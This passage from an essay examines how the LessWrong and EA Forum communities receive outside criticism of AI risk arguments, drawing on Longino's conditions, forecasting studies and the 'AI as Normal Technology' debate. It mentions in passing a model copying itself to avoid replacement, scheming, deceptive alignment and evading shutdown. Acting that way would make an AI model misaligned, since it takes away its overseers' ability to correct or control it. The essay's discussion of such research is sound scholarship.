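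The list can also mislead about what makes criticism succeed. The critics on it knew the forums' arguments well, but critics who failed may have known them just as well. Without the failures for comparison, we cannot separate what helped from what most critics have in common.

Some LessWrong members would say that the list is short because there is little good criticism. One wrote that most intelligent disagreement comes from people who haven't thought about AI risk in any depth and attack garbled versions of it. Another agreed about the psychologist Steven Pinker and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who in this member's view say things like "just unplug it". But this member also named two dissenters who had thought seriously about the arguments, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Will MacAskill. Even if the first member is right about most of the critics forum members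 have heard of, that cannot fully explain why the list is short as long as members judge how much good criticism exists by what reaches them.

A fairer test would start from a list of critiques that someone drew up without knowing how the forums had received them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would suit this test because many people reviewed it at about the same time. Researchers could collect every substantial negative review, have judges with different opinions rate the quality of each, and then check whether anyone had posted it on LessWrong or the EA Forum and how readers there responded. In the thread about Mechanize's essay, Bouchard mentioned that the philosopher David Thorstad was writing a series of replies to the book. Bouchard, one of the EA Forum's keenest readers of AI scepticism, had not yet read the replies.

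## What is lost when criticism is published elsewhere

David Thorstad's replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are public, whether or not anyone on the EA Forum reads them. Much of the criticism that the forums miss is likewise available on blogs, in journals or at conferences, so the loss is the debate that might have followed. The philosopher Helen Longino has an influential account of what good debate between critics and believers requires, which helps in judging how much that loss matters.

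### Longino's four conditions

Longino begins with a gap between data and theories. Suppose a language model in a test tries to copy itself to avoid being replaced. One researcher sees an early drive for self-preservation, and another sees a machine imitating the science fiction it was trained on. They have the same record of the test but different background assumptions, some of which have no independent evidence. Longino thinks the only protection against an arbitrary assumption is criticism, from inside the community or from other communities.

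Criticism does this job only under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Longino requires four things of a scientific community:

1. **Venues:** there are places where people can criticise one another's work.
2. **Uptake:** the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
3. **Public standards:** anyone can find out by what standards the community judges an argument.
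4. **Tempered equality of intellectual authority:** every perspective starts with some claim to a hearing, but people can lose equal standing if they don't engage with criticism or respond to it.

On the forums, a reader can object directly under a claim, and the author may answer the same day. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a mostly critical article, credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, good-faith and quick discussions that traditional venues rarely match. But the forums and their outside critics share few venues. For example, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly write papers with people from their own field.

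LessWrong also does well on public standards. It publishes its rules, its reasons for rejecting posts and the rejected posts themselves, which is more than most journals do. The philosopher Rolin (2021) restates Longino's conditions and describes this one as shared standards. That is harder to satisfy, because a critic can know LessWrong's standards, such as its request for numerical probabilities, and still reject them.

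Uptake, Longino's term for whether a community's beliefs change in response to criticism, is harder to assess. The AI 2027 forecasters corrected their model after titotal's critique, but nobody has closely tracked beliefs across the forums as a whole. Even good survey data could mislead, because a community's average belief can shift when dissenters leave, an effect called evaporative cooling, without anyone responding to an argument.

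Of Longino's norms, the forums depart furthest from tempered equality, under which a critic starts with a claim to be heard and can lose standing by ignoring objections. On LessWrong, a newcomer has to earn standing from existing members, and a rate limit can make it difficult to answer objections at all. The forums' defenders can reply that Longino was describing scientific communities, which usually require years of training before anyone gets a hearing, much more than LessWrong requires.

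Not all philosophers accept that meeting these conditions makes a community more objective. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, argues that Longino's objectivity is only agreement about standards that depend on context, and that Longino's case for including diverse people is political. If Freedman is right, meeting the conditions can't guarantee that a community is getting closer to the truth. It could still be useful in practice if communities that ignore the conditions miss more errors.

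### Errors found late and results found twice

A forum can have thousands of careful readers and still miss an error that none of them has the training to see. Suppose 20 readers each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a mistake. Together they have an 88% chance of catching it. But if only someone who knows survey design could notice it, and none of the 20 does, their chance is zero. Adding one survey researcher with a 50% chance of noticing it would help more than adding a hundred readers without that training.

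*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language in the 1970s. Several researchers reported then that apes could use sign language, in some cases by combining signs into something like sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show this with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts and often repeating their signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming risks similar mistakes, such as relying on striking anecdotes and reading human motives into behaviour.

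Summerfield and colleagues also worry about who does this research. They point, in a passage quoted by Transformer, to a small set of overlapping authors in a close community who already thought that very powerful AI might come soon. People with that expectation may be too quick to see a rogue AI in an ambiguous result. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, and Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously. Outsiders also may not always be necessary, since Terrace corrected himself. He had video to check, and he was willing to report a result he had not wanted.

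There is better evidence that separation leads people to repeat work. In early 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published a series on the Alignment Forum about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He argued that safety researchers had reinvented or renamed several ideas that other researchers already had. Safety researchers discussed "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and "superposition", the way a network packs many concepts into the same neurons. Machine learning researchers had long studied much the same problem under the names entanglement and disentanglement. Casper also compared deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until it has a chance to pursue other goals, with research on trojans, models that behave normally until they encounter a hidden trigger.

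If he was right, safety researchers lost time and missed methods and negative results that they could have found under another name. But work under a new name sometimes adds a new idea. According to the superposition hypothesis, for example, neurons become entangled because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Rediscovery can also be reassuring, because two groups that reach a result separately are less likely to have made the same mistake.

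Researchers who study language processing were still making much the same complaint in late 2025, according to Transformer. They said that newcomers to interpretability didn't engage meaningfully with mainstream academic venues and so tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. At about the same time, Google DeepMind pulled back from some work in the most popular branch of the field, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal mechanisms, though the academics' complaints may have had nothing to do with that decision. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had called the enthusiasm for that branch misguided and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

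In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, a machine learning professor who has long worked on AI safety, listed three reasons he had heard from safety researchers outside academia for avoiding academic venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. A co-author could solve the last two problems, which are practical. The first is more worrying, because people can't know whom they would want to talk to in a field they don't read.

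These examples concern technical research. They are relevant to the second premise of the AI risk argument, that nobody can reliably give powerful systems the goals people intend, because a forgotten method might help people do so. They provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Replies that critics never see

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the AI safety community. A LessWrong member who had nothing to do with the study posted its abstract and introduction, thinking others might be interested. The post drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to get through and couldn't find the main point. The poster explained that the paper was somebody else's, and a third comment suggested reformatting abstracts to make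 them easier to read.

A paper about how forum members acquire and spread their beliefs reached a forum, and nobody there discussed whether it was correct. The abstract is dense, and the reader's complaint was fair. If one of the researchers had been in the thread, they could have answered in two sentences, and the discussion might have moved on to the paper's claims.

More often, somebody does write a good reply, but the critic never learns of it. This may partly explain why LessWrong's moderators keep seeing the same objections. For example, a professor might publish an objection in a journal, and a forum member might answer it in a comment that the professor doesn't see. Other members remember the objection as refuted. The professor repeats it in a lecture, and a student submits it to LessWrong as a first post. It looks to the moderators as if the student hasn't done the reading. The professor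 may also have a good response to the comment, but forum members won't hear it.

Neither group can easily notice this kind of ignorance in itself. The forum members have an answer on record, and no colleague has seriously challenged the professor, so each side has some reason to think it has won the argument.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: building a community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. They say these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, takes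 a job at an AI company, and then sees the same ideas influencing industry, universities, journalists and governments.

These activities can depend closely on one another. The Future Fund's AI prize, for example, used forum votes to help decide which entries deserved attention. Such dependence can mislead someone outside the community who is weighing the evidence. A civil servant might read a forum essay, a forecast and a research paper that all expect powerful AI soon, and count them as three sources. But if the forecaster relied on the essay and the researcher cited the forecast, all three may rest on the essay alone.

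Researchers in every field, including climate science, train one another's students and review one another's papers to some extent. Ahmed and colleagues describe a way that mistakes could spread, but somebody would still have to find the mistakes. They set out to describe a community, not to test whether its arguments are true.

Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University, took up their concern in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes stricter research rules. He reads the study as a warning about a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. He wants researchers to make their claims easy for strangers to check, but doesn't try to change who belongs to the community. Researchers would register their plans in advance, release code and data where safe, disclose special access to models, and let an independent team try to break any major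 safety claim. He suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on such attempts.

In a pilot, Navaie looked for signs of independent checking in ten alignment papers and found none. The sample is tiny, and he coded it alone. He also counted only replications, audits and outside tests that a paper itself cites, so a paper that another team replicated a year later would still score zero. In a separate review of eight influential papers, he writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but in his own table three of the four groups average 0.75 or 1 on a scale of 0 to 2. His broader complaint still holds, because under his scoring rules a 1 means strong internal checks without an independent one, but an outside reader with the table could have caught the error.

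Navaie's rules would help less with AI risk arguments than with experiments. He scales the requirements to the stakes, and early conceptual work has to do little more than label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Many of the arguments about extinction on LessWrong would count as early conceptual work. The labels would help outsiders find weak points, but nobody would have to respond to what they found.

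### Advice to governments

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson complained that governments were turning to AI safety for answers too soon. They noted that the United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a taskforce and was planning a summit. They thought the field's mostly technical agenda was inadequate for some critical questions. At the same time, AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

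A writer in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, arguing that the culture Ahmed and colleagues describe drives much of today's research and policymaking. That influence is difficult to measure, but the flow of money and people is easier to document. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls navigating transformative AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has hired people from AI companies and from funders and recruiters linked to effective altruism.

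Advisers who share a background can still give good advice. Few people knew how to test a dangerous model in 2023, and most of those who did came from this community because its members had started early. A government that had insisted on advisers with no ties to the community would have had fewer to choose from. The danger is that officials hear several proposals that all rest on one unstated assumption, for instance that the way to reduce risk is to control who can build the most powerful systems. A good critic outside the community may reject that assumption, but officials might not know to consult them.

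### AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, did challenge that assumption in "AI as Normal Technology." They published the roughly 15,000-word essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, less than two weeks after the *AI 2027* scenario appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate three things that people often confuse: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each has its own obstacles. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons, especially where mistakes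 are dangerous.

They also doubt that safety depends on giving an AI the right goals, because people can limit what a system is allowed to do, monitor it, and keep other defences in place in case it misbehaves. They recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of failure. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They dispute the first premise of the AI risk argument, about the arrival of AI that outperforms people, and the third, about whether a system with goals that conflict with people's could succeed, and so they give governments different advice.

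In July, Scott Alexander and the group behind *AI 2027*, who are closely associated with LessWrong, responded with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" on the group's blog. They argued that adoption was already fast, because people in medicine, law and government were using chatbots without waiting for anyone to show that this was safe. They denied that AI progress had any firm speed limit. They also thought that control without alignment would eventually fail against systems much more capable than people, and that governments should prepare for a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive.

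In September Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it was hard to find a middle ground. In their view each side had a whole worldview, with its own account of how technology changes society, so the two sides interpreted the same evidence differently. Even so, in November they and several of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint article in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. They agreed on these points, among others:

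- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, by which they meant, roughly, AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people can.
- If strong AGI arrived in the near future, it would not be a normal technology.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Alignment is unsolved, and AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions.
- Governments should require more transparency and learn to track what AI companies are doing.
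- A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The *AI 2027* team still thought strong AGI might come within years, and Narayanan and Kapoor still doubted it, but readers could now see that much of their disagreement was about whether and when such a system would arrive. Someone who knew only the titles of the two pieces might have thought that one side considered AI trivial and the other expected today's chatbots to take over.

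This exchange is evidence against the idea that outside criticism is lost unless it appears on a forum. The critics published where academics and policymakers would see their work, the people they disagreed with wrote a long reply, and within seven months the two sides had a common text. But it took critics who were already prominent. Narayanan and Kapoor had written a successful book, *AI Snake Oil*, and had a large newsletter audience, so the *AI 2027* team had good reason to respond. On a forum, a comment thread would probably have cleared up what "normal" meant within a day.

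### The case for keeping groups apart

Separation can protect a good idea from early bad luck. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists choosing between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that looks better so far, shares the results with connected colleagues, and reconsiders. If the better method does badly at first and everyone hears about it at once, they may all abandon it, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake.

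Zollman compared a network in which everyone is connected, a wheel in which all information passes through one central member, and a cycle in which each member hears only from two neighbours. The cycle was the most likely to settle on the right answer, but it took longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the history of stomach ulcers, in which researchers dropped the theory that bacteria caused ulcers in favour of a theory about acid, until a new staining method revealed the bacterium. If the acid theory had spread more slowly, more people might have kept testing the bacterial theory.

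Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one large community would abandon a correct theory 10% of the time, while three separate groups, each smaller and easier to mislead, might each do so 20% of the time. If the groups' mistakes are independent, all three will abandon the theory less than 1% of the time. On this reasoning, it is useful that Princeton computer scientists and Berkeley rationalists don't read all the same posts, and if they come to agree, their agreement will be stronger evidence that they are right.

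Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner found that Zollman's result disappears if the community is larger or if one method is clearly better than the other, so it holds mainly for hard questions that few people are studying. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is certainly hard, but it doesn't fit the model well because nobody can run repeated trials. Many outside critics also study other questions, such as bias in hiring software, and that work doesn't preserve a rival estimate of extinction risk.

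Even the best-performing network in Zollman's model, a cycle, connects its members, so a good result eventually reaches everyone, one neighbour at a time. Groups with no contact would keep their different opinions indefinitely, including the wrong ones. The model therefore supports moderate contact, such as a crosspost, a joint article or a researcher like Casper who reads both literatures.

Researchers may already see each other's work before it is formally published. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time important papers reach a conference, people have usually seen them on Twitter. Academic publication would also slow the discussion. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Overworked reviewers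 increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. A critic who leaves the forums for a journal may get a slower and less careful reading.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether critics or believers would change their minds if they talked at length. It recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. All 11 people in the concerned group were experts.

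They spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, making forecasts and discussing their reasons. They also looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the danger. These were the median forecasts:

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
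| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The institute concluded that neither group had moved substantially towards the other. With 11 people in each group, one or two changes of mind can shift a median, so even the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% may not mean much.

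One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups had broadly similar expectations for the next few years, but disagreed about the following decades and about how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that dramatic forecasts usually fail. The concerned experts gave more weight to the fact that people have never shared the world with anything more intelligent than themselves.

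The two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were surprisingly close. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could do terrible damage, but that this would take much longer or stop short of extinction. In an ordinary online argument, the two groups might never have discovered this.

The study is the strongest evidence that bringing outside critics onto the forums would change few minds. Its participants were paid to engage patiently with one another, and they still disagreed widely at the end. But the institute deliberately chose people at the extremes, who had already formed firm opinions. A student who has read ten alarming posts and no good reply might respond differently to an eleventh post that disagrees. The sceptics were also mostly generalists, who could question the concerned experts' forecasts but were less likely to spot a technical mistake like the one titotal found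 in the *AI 2027* model.

### What critics lose by staying away

Critics who avoid the forums may spend years attacking a version of the argument for AI risk that few members hold. Many outside critics still respond to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, although forum members have since revised or dropped parts of it. A critic who posted a one-page summary of the argument and asked members what it got wrong would probably get useful corrections the same day, with much less effort than reading the forum's old posts.

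Critics who publish elsewhere also give up some influence. People who work on safety at the leading AI companies read LessWrong, and many of them will never read a journal of science and technology studies. The forum's comment section is one of the few places where a stranger can put an objection directly to these employees, which matters to a critic who wants to change what the companies do. A critic who wants to persuade legislators or other academics loses less.

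Critics who stay away can also lose credibility. Longino argues that people lose equal standing when they fail to respond to criticism. A critic who repeats an objection for ten years without mentioning the published replies gives forum members a fair reason to stop listening, just as forum members who ignore a careful paper give its author a reason to stop writing for them.

None of this requires critics to become regular members. They could let someone else post their work and spend an afternoon answering comments, or agree to a written exchange with one opponent, as Narayanan and Kapoor eventually did. They got a response without earning karma on any forum. A graduate student with the same argument but no book or newsletter would have had a much harder time getting a reply from the *AI 2027* team.
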